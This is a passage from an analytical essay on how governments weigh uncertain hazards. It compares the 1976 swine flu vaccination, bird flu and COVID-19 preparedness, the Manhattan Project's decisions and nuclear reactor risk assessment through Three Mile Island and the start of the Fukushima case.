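A rough calculation gives them some support. Suppose vaccination would have prevented half the deaths in a pandemic as mild as that of 1968, or about 17,000. If the chance of such a pandemic was 2%, the programme would have prevented about 340 deaths on average, at a cost of roughly $400,000 each. That is less than $1.5 million in 2005 prices, far below the cost EPA was willing to impose on industry to prevent one case of cancer from asbestos.

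The vaccine's side effect weakens the case for vaccination. By January 1977 officials put the risk of dying from it at one in 2 million, or about 100 deaths if 200 million people were vaccinated. On the same assumptions, vaccination would save more lives than it took only if the chance of a pandemic was above 100 / 17,000, or about 0.6%. Most of the experts' private estimates in March were higher than that. By December, after almost no further cases in nine months, a chance that high was much harder to believe.

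The stronger criticism is that Ford could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided later whether to use it. Stockpiling would have saved little money, because vaccine accounted for $100 million of the estimated cost, but it would have spared healthy people the side effect while officials watched for a second outbreak. Sencer's staff rejected this because air travel might spread the virus faster than clinics could respond, and a vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune. Some sceptical state officials later said they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of a new outbreak. Nobody tested either claim. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend that officials answer Alexander's question in advance by writing down what evidence would make them change course.

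### Bird flu and the 2005 plan

The H5N1 virus killed six people in Hong Kong in 1997 and reappeared in 2003. By 1 November 2005 the World Health Organization had counted 122 human cases since its return, in Vietnam, Thailand, Indonesia and Cambodia, and 62 of them had been fatal. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from birds. The swine flu of 1976 had spread between people but killed only one, whereas H5N1 killed about half the people known to have caught it but did not spread easily between them. Either virus would have had to change in a way nobody had observed to cause a pandemic like that of 1918.

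President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion that day. He said that no pandemic existed and that there was no evidence that one was imminent. CIDRAP News' *Bush asks $7.1 billion to prepare for flu pandemic* (2005) lists the main items:

- $2.8 billion to develop faster ways of making vaccine, using cell cultures instead of eggs
- $1.2 billion for enough H5N1 vaccine for 20 million people
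- $1 billion for antiviral drugs
- $583 million for emergency plans
- $251 million to help Asian countries detect and control outbreaks

The administration had asked for $120 million in February and another $150 million in July. The new request was 26 times their combined size, although the evidence on H5N1 had changed much less. The virus had reached birds in Europe, but it still did not pass easily between people. In October, Terrence Tumpey and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had reconstructed the 1918 virus and that it killed mice. Other researchers concluded from its genes that it had probably come from birds. These findings were evidence of how a bird virus could cause a terrible pandemic, but they could not show whether H5N1 would.

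Two influences on Bush's pandemic planning had little to do with new science. His homeland security adviser, Fran Townsend, recalls in Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005* that Bush read a history of the 1918 pandemic during his summer holiday and then wanted a national strategy. At the end of August, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and the government's response failed badly. Editorials quoted in The Week accused Bush of being overeager to show leadership, and pointed out that New Orleans had also had a plan. If Townsend's memory is right, Bush had the idea before Katrina, but the hurricane made another failure to prepare more politically dangerous. Congress already knew that the flu vaccine supply was fragile, because a production failure in 2004 had cut off half the country's supply of injectable vaccine.

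Congress granted most of the money Bush wanted for pandemic flu. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) records $3.8 billion in December 2005, in a law that also paid for hurricane relief, and $2.3 billion in June 2006. The health department's pandemic flu funding rose from $182 million in 2005 to $5.7 billion in 2006, then fell to $100 million in 2007, partly because the 2006 total included money meant for 2007. But by November 2007 Congress had still not provided the $1.2 billion Bush had wanted for the third year, and Bush had vetoed two larger spending bills that contained money for pandemic flu.

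A new swine flu, not H5N1, caused the next pandemic in 2009, and it was milder than planners had feared. The 2005 plan was still a safer bet than the 1976 programme, because factories that can make vaccine quickly are useful against any strain, and building them exposes nobody to side effects.

### Britain's rehearsals

The British government began publishing a national register of risks in 2008 and put pandemic influenza at or near the top. According to the 2017 edition, a flu pandemic could make half the population ill and kill up to 750,000 people, while an outbreak of some other new infectious disease was expected to kill no more than about 100. Government spending on flu precautions included £424 million between 2006 and 2013 for a stockpile of Tamiflu, a flu drug that was of no use against a coronavirus.

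The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) describes a series of exercises that officials also held between 2003 and 2018. The best known, Exercise Cygnus, simulated a flu pandemic over three days in 2016. Its report concluded that the country could not cope with the "extreme demands" of a severe pandemic. Earlier that year, a smaller exercise, Alice, had simulated an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease.

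Cygnus led to 22 recommendations. According to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*, Scotland had not completed eight of them when COVID-19 arrived. One was to test whether masks and other protective equipment fitted staff, which is cheap. Another was to expand social care, which would have required permanent spending on extra beds and staff that might stand idle. Local councils are responsible for much of that care in England, but Peters's *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector* reports evidence to the Inquiry that the government had kept the lessons of Cygnus from them. After 2018, preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal also took staff away from work on pandemics.

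The Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Baroness Hallett, found that planning for influenza had left the country badly prepared for the pandemic that came. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports the Inquiry's criticism that planners had concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease, had hardly considered how to stop it spreading, and had treated a certain level of illness and death as inevitable.

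Cygnus had shown that Britain was unready even for a flu pandemic, which it expected. The common defence that Britain prepared for the wrong disease explains why it had Tamiflu and lacked plans to trace contacts on a large scale. It does not explain the problems with masks or the shortage of social care, which would have mattered just as much in a flu pandemic.

Exercise Cygnus showed officials a serious weakness but led to little spending. Nobody had died, few people outside government knew about the exercise, and ministers faced no deadline. In 1976 Sencer had weaker evidence, but his proposal had a price and a deadline, and it was set out in a document that would embarrass the president if he refused.

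### Spending since COVID-19

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans and over 200,000 people in Britain. Governments that required observed harm before paying for protection now had more of it than any asbestos regulator ever had. Congress approved more than $4 trillion to deal with the disease and its economic effects, but it was much less willing to pay for protection against the next pandemic.

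In September 2021 the Biden administration published a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests, treatments and early warning. One aim was to have a vaccine ready for use within about 100 days of identifying a new threat. Congress did not fund the plan. In March 2022 the administration requested about $88 billion over five years, which Congress also declined to fund.

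The plan looks cheap by the break-even formula. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, counting deaths and illness as well as lost output. If the plan would have halved the loss from a similar pandemic, it was worth its cost at any probability above $65.3 billion / (0.5 × $16,000 billion), or about 0.8% over the decade. If a pandemic that bad happens once a century, the chance of one is about 10% per decade.

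It is reasonable to doubt that the plan would have halved the loss. In 2019 an international index of health security ranked the United States first for preparedness and Britain second, and both then suffered heavily from covid-19. Spending on preparedness may buy less protection than its advocates suppose. But even if the plan had reduced the loss by only a twentieth, the break-even probability would have been about 8%, so these doubts are a stronger reason to improve the plan than to go without one.

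In May 2025, under the next administration, the US health department ended its support for a bird flu vaccine that Moderna was developing with messenger RNA (mRNA), the technology behind the most widely used American COVID-19 vaccines. The H5N1 bird flu virus had by then been spreading among American dairy cattle for more than a year, and a patient in Louisiana had died of it. In August the department began closing 22 other mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against infections like COVID-19 and flu. Many vaccine researchers rejected this, since trials and later studies had found that the vaccines greatly reduced severe illness. The department was putting a similar sum into pandemic vaccines made by an older method that uses inactivated whole viruses.

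The main attraction of mRNA vaccines is speed. In 2020 Moderna gave the first trial dose of its vaccine about ten weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Sencer had wanted to commit the government to a vaccination program in March 1976 partly because egg-grown vaccine took so long to make. A government that can produce vaccine quickly has less reason to act on weak evidence, because it can wait to see whether a virus spreads. Cancelling the research therefore makes it more likely that a future president will have to decide, as Ford did, whether to pay for a vaccine before knowing if it will be needed.

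International action has also been slow. WHO members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after the United States announced it was leaving the organisation. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they complete an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous outbreaks and get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. Like the Vienna Convention on ozone, the agreement postponed the most expensive commitments.

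Negotiators missed their first target date for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex, May 2026. At a meeting that September, they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that they reached no consensus, though delegates said their positions were converging. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the leadership of the talks changed in November. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027, more than seven years after COVID-19 began.

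Britain's four governments replied to the Inquiry's first report within about six months, and the country held another large exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025.

Governments had listed the hazard, expected it and just lived through it, so lack of evidence cannot explain these refusals. They refused partly because a pandemic is unlikely in any one year, which means a government can nearly always postpone preparation without one striking before the next election. Voters also seem to give more credit for relief than for prevention. Bush's request succeeded when the failed response to Hurricane Katrina was still recent, and the sum was small enough to fit into a hurricane relief bill. Biden's request was nine times as large and reached Congress when many people wanted to stop thinking about pandemics.

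### The five questions

1. **When did the first credible warning come?** For swine flu, in February 1976. For H5N1, in 1997, when it killed six people in Hong Kong. Britain had been rehearsing for pandemics since at least 2003, and Exercise Cygnus showed in 2016 that it was unready for one.
2. **When did the first costly action come?** In April 1976, two months after the warning, and in December 2005, eight years after it. Britain stockpiled drugs from 2006 but had not completed the work that Cygnus called for by 2020.
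3. **What new evidence arrived in between?** In 1976, signs that the virus had spread between recruits, and none that it had spread further. Before the 2005 plan, 62 more deaths, the reconstruction of the 1918 virus and the arrival of H5N1 in Europe, along with a hurricane that provided no evidence about flu.
4. **What did the action cost, and who paid?** American taxpayers paid about $135 million in 1976 and $6.1 billion in 2005–06. A few hundred people also paid for the first programme with their health, and some with their lives.
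5. **Had anyone already observed harm?** One death in 1976, and 62 deaths abroad by November 2005. After 2020 governments had seen millions of deaths, and the US Congress still declined to fund the main American plan.

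## The atomic bomb project

Congress would not fund the main pandemic plan even after COVID-19, but in 1942 the US government committed hundreds of millions of dollars to protection against a weapon that did not exist. It acted on physicists' sound calculations that an atomic bomb would work and a largely mistaken fear that Germany was already building one.

An Allied bomb was an unusual precaution against a German one. It could protect Allied cities only by threatening retaliation. It would also give its owner enormous military power whether or not Germany was trying to build a bomb, so officials had a reason to want it even if they doubted the hazard. A ban on CFCs or a stockpile of vaccine offers a government no comparable benefit.

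### A letter and $6,000

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. This process, fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which might split other nuclei in a chain reaction. The official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, describes American-born physicists as so unused to military work that they hardly knew what to do about the discovery. The early appeals for government support came mainly from a small group of foreign-born physicists around the Hungarian Leo Szilard. The army and navy gave them no money, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*.

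Szilard then drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, wrote that a chain reaction could almost certainly be achieved soon, but that a bomb was only "conceivable" and "much less certain". He warned that such a bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a port, though it could well be too heavy for an aircraft. His hints about Germany were that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments.

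Einstein suggested only that someone Roosevelt trusted should keep officials informed, secure uranium ore and help raise money from private donors. The economist Alexander Sachs delivered the letter on 11 October 1939, six weeks after war had begun in Europe. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee, which received $6,000 for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). This response was reasonable, given that Einstein himself doubted that the bomb would be practical.

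### From tonnes to kilograms

The doubt came from the composition of uranium. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238, and only 0.7% is the slightly lighter form, or isotope, uranium-235. Fission releases fast neutrons, but collisions in ordinary uranium slow them to speeds at which uranium-238 absorbs them without splitting, and the reaction dies out.

Physicists had considered adding water to slow the neutrons further, because very slow neutrons split uranium-235 easily. Adding water might work in a power source but not in a bomb. Each step of the reaction would take about a ten-thousandth of a second, slow enough that the heat would burst the container and let the neutrons escape before the reaction released much more energy than ordinary explosives would.

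Early in 1940 Otto Frisch, a refugee physicist at Birmingham, asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235. Peierls had published a theory of such reactions the previous autumn but had not put any numbers into it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Frisch and Peierls, in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, written that March, argued that fast neutrons would split almost every uranium-235 nucleus they hit, so the bomb would need no water. The number of neutrons N would then grow as

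N = N₀e^(t/τ),

where N₀ is the starting number, t is time and τ is about four billionths of a second. At that rate, a single neutron would multiply to match the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium in about a quarter of a millionth of a second. The metal would begin to fly apart, but not before the reaction had released a large amount of energy.

The other question was how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. A small lump loses too many neutrons through its surface to sustain the reaction. The smallest sphere that can sustain it has what physicists call the critical mass, and Frisch and Peierls calculated that its radius is about 0.8 times the average distance a neutron travels before hitting a nucleus. They put that distance at 2.6 cm, which gives a radius r of 2.1 cm. With a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, the critical mass is

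M = (4/3)πr³ × 15 ≈ 600 grams.

Frisch and Peierls suggested a bomb of about 1 kg. The estimate was far too low because they assumed that a nucleus was about three times as easy to hit as it is. The critical mass depends on the cube of that error, so the true figure was nearly thirty times larger, according to a note added to the memorandum in 1994. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), an analysis of the physics, still calls their reasoning "fundamentally sound".

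Even with a thirtyfold error, an aircraft could still carry the bomb. By contrast, American scientists calculated in 1941 that a bomb made of uranium-238 would need about 27,000 kg of it, if it worked at all. Separating the isotopes therefore reduced the uranium needed from tonnes to kilograms, but it required a kind of factory that nobody had built.

### Checking the calculation

The British government asked a group of scientists, called the MAUD Committee, to examine whether a uranium bomb was possible. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote in its July report that its members had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but had come to think that 25 lb (11 kg) of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. They put the cost of a plant making enough for three bombs a month at about £5 million, and expected it to supply the uranium for a first bomb before 1944. They admitted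 that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because anything below the critical mass would not explode.

This work was slow to reach Americans who could act on it. According to the Nuclear Museum, Lyman Briggs, the head of the Uranium Committee, had locked the British reports in his safe without showing them to the committee's members. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, discovered this on a visit and told Ernest Lawrence, a prominent American physicist, about the British findings. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, had meanwhile received a draft of the MAUD report through his London office.

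Bush had already asked the US National Academy of Sciences for advice twice. In May 1941 its committee, led by the physicist Arthur Compton, gave "better than even chances" of a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, perhaps within 18 months. Such a reaction would have been useful mainly for producing power. A second report in July disappointed Bush. The Americans had spent much of 1941 on a different question from the British, who had been studying a bomb. For the third report, according to *The Manhattan Project*, Bush told Compton to work out a bomb's critical mass and destructive power, partly to verify the British results.

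In November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) called the prospect of a fission bomb "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". But its committee could narrow the mass of uranium-235 needed only to between 2 and 100 kg. Nobody had enough separated uranium-235 to measure how readily fast neutrons split it, and two interpretations of measurements on ordinary uranium gave answers that differed by a factor of six. The committee was also more cautious than the British about the damage, expecting each kilogram to be as destructive as about 30 tons of TNT, a fifth of the British figure.

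The two committees did not reach their conclusions fully independently, because the Americans used a British calculation of the bomb's efficiency. But the Americans also made their own calculations, two of which gave similar results. They disagreed with the British about damage, which suggests that they were not simply endorsing the British report.

### Roosevelt's decisions

Roosevelt approved a faster programme on 9 October 1941, without waiting for the third review. Bush had told him about the British findings and stressed how uncertain they were. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Bush was to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but needed further permission to begin production. The academy's committee likewise proposed spending "some millions of dollars" on trial equipment and measurements before committing any large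 sums.

In March, Bush (1942) listed contracts totaling about $2.6 million in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*. He reported that a bomb now seemed more powerful and production more certain. Two days later, Roosevelt (1942) replied in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* that time was "very much of the essence". In June he approved a plan for full-scale production, and the army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project.

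Engineers with industrial experience reviewed the plans in November. In early December, physicists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, using slow neutrons in ordinary uranium. This showed that a reactor could make plutonium, a new element that physicists expected to work as an alternative explosive, but it did not show that either uranium or plutonium would explode. Later that month, Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) put the cost at around $400 million, of which $85 million was already available.

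The main estimates changed as follows:

| Date | Estimate by | Uranium-235 for one bomb | Cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 1 kg | "Certainly not prohibitive" | No date |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | 11 kg | £5 million for the separation plant | End of 1943 |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | 2–100 kg | $80–130 million | Three or four years |
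| December 1942 | Bush | 25 kg | $400 million | Probably by mid-1945 |

The project eventually cost about $2 billion. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, put the cost of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, at about $1.2 billion. The British had expected a single plant to cost £5 million, or about $20 million at the wartime exchange rate. By mid-August 1945, Oak Ridge had produced about 70 kg of enriched uranium, enough for one bomb.

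The scientists correctly predicted that a bomb would work but badly underestimated its cost. The low early estimates made it easier to start the project, and Roosevelt never had to decide in 1941 whether a bomb was worth $2 billion.

### How little anyone knew about Germany

Frisch and Peierls wrote that they had "no information" that anyone else had thought of the same bomb. They considered it quite possible that Germany was building one, because the relevant physics was already public and the inventor of the separation method they favored worked in Munich. They warned that no shelter would be effective and said the best reply would be a counter-threat. They argued that it would be too late to start once Germany had a bomb, because separating the uranium would take at least several months.

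The MAUD Committee knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, a rare form of water useful in some reactors. But it concluded that heavy water was unlikely to be of immediate value for a weapon. Its stronger argument was that the British method would probably occur to "any capable physicist". According to the Nuclear Museum, refugee scientists in the United States thought that Germany had a two-year lead and might have a usable weapon by 1942 or 1943.

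American officials did little to check how far Germany's work had advanced. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that he had no indication of the state of the enemy programme and had taken no definite steps to find out. By December army intelligence was collecting what it could, but Bush still called comparisons with Germany "nearly pure speculation" and thought it entirely possible that the Germans were six months or a year ahead.

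Some evidence was reassuring. Peierls went through German scientific journals for the first few years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. Popp and colleagues count about 500 wartime papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in those journals, many by the people Germany would have needed to build a bomb. In 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the American bomb laboratory, saw a German paper that suggested ignorance of a crucial point, but he warned that it might be a deception. Unlike a virus or a mineral fibre, German scientists could have misled investigators by publishing harmless papers to hide secret work, so a prudent official could not treat the journals as proof.

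In November 1944, Alsos, an American mission that followed the Allied armies to look for German atomic research, settled the question by capturing papers at Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him as adding that German reactor research was far behind.

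Popp and colleagues conclude that a German uranium bomb was never practical, and that a few plutonium bombs were barely conceivable if Germany had made a major effort from about mid-1940. They think German scientists never tried to build a bomb. The historian Mark Walker thinks whether they tried depends on what counts as trying, since they made what progress they could with the resources they had. Both sides agree that Germany never began an industrial programme. The German bomb was a false alarm by the definition used for other hazards.

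After overestimating one adversary, officials made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union within a few years. According to Houghton, a historian of atomic intelligence, the Soviets produced a bomb almost four years earlier than American national security experts had expected.

### Two thresholds

The Roosevelt administration demanded much stronger evidence that a bomb would work than evidence that Germany was building one. Panels of scientists in Britain and the United States examined the physics, and engineers then reviewed the production plans. By December 1942 the physicists put the chance that uranium-235 would explode at 95% or higher, which is in the European Environment Agency's band for proof beyond reasonable doubt. No comparable panel examined the evidence on Germany, and Vannevar Bush did not estimate the probability that it was building a bomb.

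James Conant, a chemist who worked closely with Bush, had wanted to shelve uranium research until after the war. He changed his mind in September 1941, when colleagues showed him specific plans for a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014), he said that if anyone was going to build one, "we must do it first". Once he had learned that a bomb was feasible, the possibility that someone else would build one was enough to persuade him. American officials now make a similar argument about China and artificial intelligence.

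The break-even formula, p > C / (rD), helps explain the difference. Suppose a German bomb would have cost the Allies $300 billion, roughly what the United States spent on the whole war, and an Allied bomb would have halved the danger. At the estimated cost of $400 million, the project was worthwhile if the chance of a German bomb was above 0.4 / (0.5 × 300), or about 0.3%. At the final cost of $2 billion, the threshold would have been about 1.3%. Even without good intelligence, an official could think the chance was higher than that.

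But an Allied bomb that did not work would have protected nobody. In the formula, r would be close to zero, and no level of threat would justify the cost. Feasibility also affected p, because if the Allies could build a bomb, Germany might be able to as well. So it was reasonable to investigate the physics first.

The mistake was to assume that Germany would do what it was capable of. Frisch and Peierls had also thought a separation plant might be too small to attract attention. Once American engineers began designing Oak Ridge, which eventually used almost 1% of the country's electricity, they had good reason to think a German plant would be hard to hide. A serious intelligence effort in early 1942 would have cost very little compared with the project, even if it could not have ruled out a German bomb.

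### Insurance or a weapon

The desire for power was a motive from the start. The MAUD Committee wrote that the work would be worthwhile even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, because no nation would want to be without such a weapon. In December 1942 Bush argued that if other countries were going to build atomic power plants, which might yield an explosive as a by-product, the United States had to build them too.

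If insurance against a German bomb had been the only motive, the Alsos findings at Strasbourg should at least have prompted officials to consider stopping. The project continued without a pause and tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By late 1944 the government had already paid for most of the plants, so finishing was cheap compared with starting again, and it was still fighting Japan. Neither reason had anything to do with insurance against Germany. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein's view that the goal shifted gradually from a deterrent to a weapon for striking first.

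### Did the government act on theory alone?

The Manhattan Project looks like the best evidence that a government will pay heavily for protection against a hazard known only from theory. No atomic bomb had harmed anyone, and nobody could check the theory by exploding a small one. The government still spent nearly all of the project's $2 billion before the first test.

The calculations, however, rested on laboratory measurements of nuclei, and the early spending paid for more measurements. Roosevelt also increased funding in stages, from $6,000 to a few million dollars and then to hundreds of millions, so each stage produced evidence before the next. This followed the economists' advice about irreversible spending, although the government began designing and building plants before it had completed the smaller trials.

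Entering the war made a larger difference than new technical evidence. In October 1941, when the United States was still formally at peace but was arming Britain and its navy was already clashing with German submarines, Roosevelt approved research but not production. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor that December provided no evidence about uranium or German physics, yet within seven months he had approved a full programme. The technical evidence also improved during those months, but not nearly as much as spending grew.

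The war also removed the usual obstacles. The project's final cost was less than 1% of American war spending. Because the project was secret, few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. No industry stood to lose a market. Bush recommended that the government cover its contractors' liability for accidents, including the very unlikely case of a reactor destroying all life over a large area. In 1976, vaccine makers had to wait months for similar protection.

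War alone did not persuade governments to fund a bomb. Germany had the discoverers of fission and was at war from September 1939, but spent only about 10 million marks (about $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate) on its uranium research. Popp and colleagues argue that German officials could not have made a responsible decision to build a bomb, because nobody had given them an analysis like the one by Frisch and Peierls. In June 1942, the month Roosevelt approved production, the German armaments minister Albert Speer concluded that pursuing a bomb was futile. The comparison is imperfect because Germany also had fewer resources and, after quickly defeating France in 1940, saw little need for a new weapon.

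Britain had the evidence before the United States did and was much closer to Germany. But by the end of 1942, Britain had no plans to build a full-scale plant during the war, partly because it was short of workers and materials. Both governments decided on the basis of theory that a bomb was worth pursuing, but only the United States had the resources to build one at the time.

### The five questions

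1. **When did the first credible warning come?** In August 1939, from Einstein, though he thought a bomb much less certain than a chain reaction. Frisch and Peierls gave the first convincing account of how one would work in March 1940.
2. **When did the first costly action come?** In June 1942, when Roosevelt approved full-scale production. His decision of October 1941 had committed the government only to research.
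3. **What new evidence arrived in between?** The Frisch–Peierls calculation, the MAUD report and the American reviews made a bomb look feasible. Almost no reliable evidence arrived about Germany, but the United States entered the war.
4. **What did the action cost, and who paid?** About $2 billion, which American taxpayers paid. The bombs also killed more than 100,000 people in Japan, which Bush had not considered a serious competitor in the race to build one.
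5. **Had anyone already observed harm?** No. Nobody had ever built an atomic bomb, and the first one to harm anyone was American.

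## Nuclear reactor safety

Engineers who built nuclear power stations had to predict how often a controlled chain reaction would go wrong. In 1975 an official American study calculated that small leaks and operators' mistakes could melt a reactor's core, but the regulator made little use of it until a core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979. In 2008 the owner of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant received a calculation that a tsunami could rise more than five metres above the ground its reactors stood on. The owner asked for further study and was still waiting for the results when a larger tsunami struck in March 2011.

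In both accidents the reactors had already shut down. Radioactive material in the fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so pumps must keep water moving through the core for days. If the water boils away, the fuel melts and may release radioactive material.

### How engineers calculate an accident

For decades American regulators did not estimate how likely a serious accident was. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes their approach as qualitative. The regulators chose a set of accidents that every plant had to withstand, made cautious assumptions about each, and required several layers of protection. A 1957 government study estimated that a very bad accident might kill 3,400 people, but nobody could say how improbable it was.

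The Reactor Safety Study of October 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first full attempt to supply the missing number. Its method, probabilistic risk assessment, has five steps:

1. List the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a failed pump, and estimate from operating records how often each occurs.
2. For each event, list the equipment and people that must respond, in order. Each either succeeds or fails, so the possibilities branch like a tree.
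3. Estimate the chance of each failure, if necessary by breaking a system down into valves, switches and wires with known failure rates.
4. Multiply the numbers along each branch, then add up the branches that end in a melted core.
5. Estimate how much radioactive material each kind of accident would release, and how many people it would harm.

Here is one branch, with invented numbers. Suppose a reactor loses its normal supply of cooling water once a year, which makes a relief valve open. The valve sticks open one time in 50. Operators fail to notice and close a backup valve one time in 10, and one time in 10 they also turn down the emergency pumps. The chance of all this in a given year is

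1 × 1/50 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/5,000.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one takes the earlier failures into account. If one misleading gauge causes both of the operators' mistakes, the second is almost certain once they have made the first, and the combined probability is closer to 1 in 500. Engineers who overlook such a link can be wrong by a factor of ten even if they measured every part correctly.

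Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Regulators had concentrated on sudden breaks in large pipes, but the team found that small leaks and operator error added significantly to the danger. Critics attacked the calculations, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. According to an NRC history, Lewis's group praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the "soothing tones" of the summary, which left out how uncertain the estimates were. The commissioners accepted these criticisms early in 1979 and told their staff to use the technique with caution, which one official recalled as having a "chilling effect".

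The criticism of the study's totals was fair, but the study's ranking of weak points was less sensitive to such errors. Inspectors could have used the ranking to decide where to look even if no one trusted the figure of 1 in 20,000.

### A near miss and three memos

By then, nearly all of the sequence of failures described above had already occurred once. On 24 September 1977, a false signal cut off feedwater at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened. The valve then stuck open because a relay was missing from its control circuit, according to an NRC accident analysis.

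The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. As steam escaped, the pressure fell and water elsewhere in the system began to boil. The bubbles pushed water up into the tank, so its gauge showed a rising level while the reactor was losing water. The operators relied on the gauge and cut back the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they closed the backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and nothing serious followed.

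In November Joe Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, suggested in a memo that the company warn its customers. Devanney recounts in *A Little Background* that a colleague in the department that trained operators replied with a sarcastic memo saying the Davis-Besse crew had done the right thing. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, the head of the company's emergency cooling group, wrote a much stronger memo, warning that the same event at full power might well have damaged the fuel. The President's Commission on Three Mile Island later found that the company and the NRC had both investigated Davis-Besse and disregarded warnings that operators needed clear instructions.

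New instructions would have cost almost nothing, so expense cannot explain the delay. The engineers' knowledge had not reached the operators who needed it. The warning was also easier to dismiss because the incident caused no harm, although luck and low power had done much to prevent it.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979 the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, this one running close to full power. The relief valve stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, which led the operators to think it had closed. When they saw the pressurizer filling, they cut back the emergency pumps. Derivan, who had been the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse on the day of its near miss, defends them in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. Nobody closed the backup valve for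 more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material. The average dose to the two million people living nearby was smaller than that from a chest X-ray. The President's Commission projected about 0.7 extra cancer deaths among them over their lifetimes, compared with about 325,000 from other causes, so no study could detect the difference.

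The Three Mile Island accident was only moderate evidence that Rasmussen's estimate of the total risk of a core melt was too low. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melted core in that time was about 500 / 20,000, or 2.5%, which is unlikely but not absurd. The accident was stronger evidence that the study had identified the right type of accident, because a small leak and operator error had caused it, as the study had foreseen. According to the NRC's history, the accident "destroyed a reactor, but it saved a report". Regulators went back to the study, and risk assessment now has a major role in their work.

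The accident led to spending and rules that the study had not. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year. It then required better training and control rooms, instruments that show whether a relief valve is really open, and plans for evacuating the surrounding area. The owners of other reactors paid for these changes, which cost tens of millions of dollars at many plants. Cleaning up the damaged reactor took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Delays at unfinished plants cost much more, but it is hard to say how much of that the accident caused, because interest rates were high and utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s as growth in electricity demand slowed.

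A reactor had come close enough to disaster to frighten the public, and more than 100,000 people had left their homes for several days, though nobody had died. Officials could no longer treat a meltdown as a purely theoretical risk.

### The forecast at Fukushima

The Japanese government's Earthquake Research Committee published a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench, off the country's Pacific coast, in July 2002. It covered "tsunami earthquakes", which shake the ground only weakly but raise very large waves. The committee counted three along the trench in about 400 years, or one every 133 years. If they strike at random, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is

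1 − e^(−30/133) ≈ 20%,

which was the committee's figure. It concluded that the next could occur anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one.

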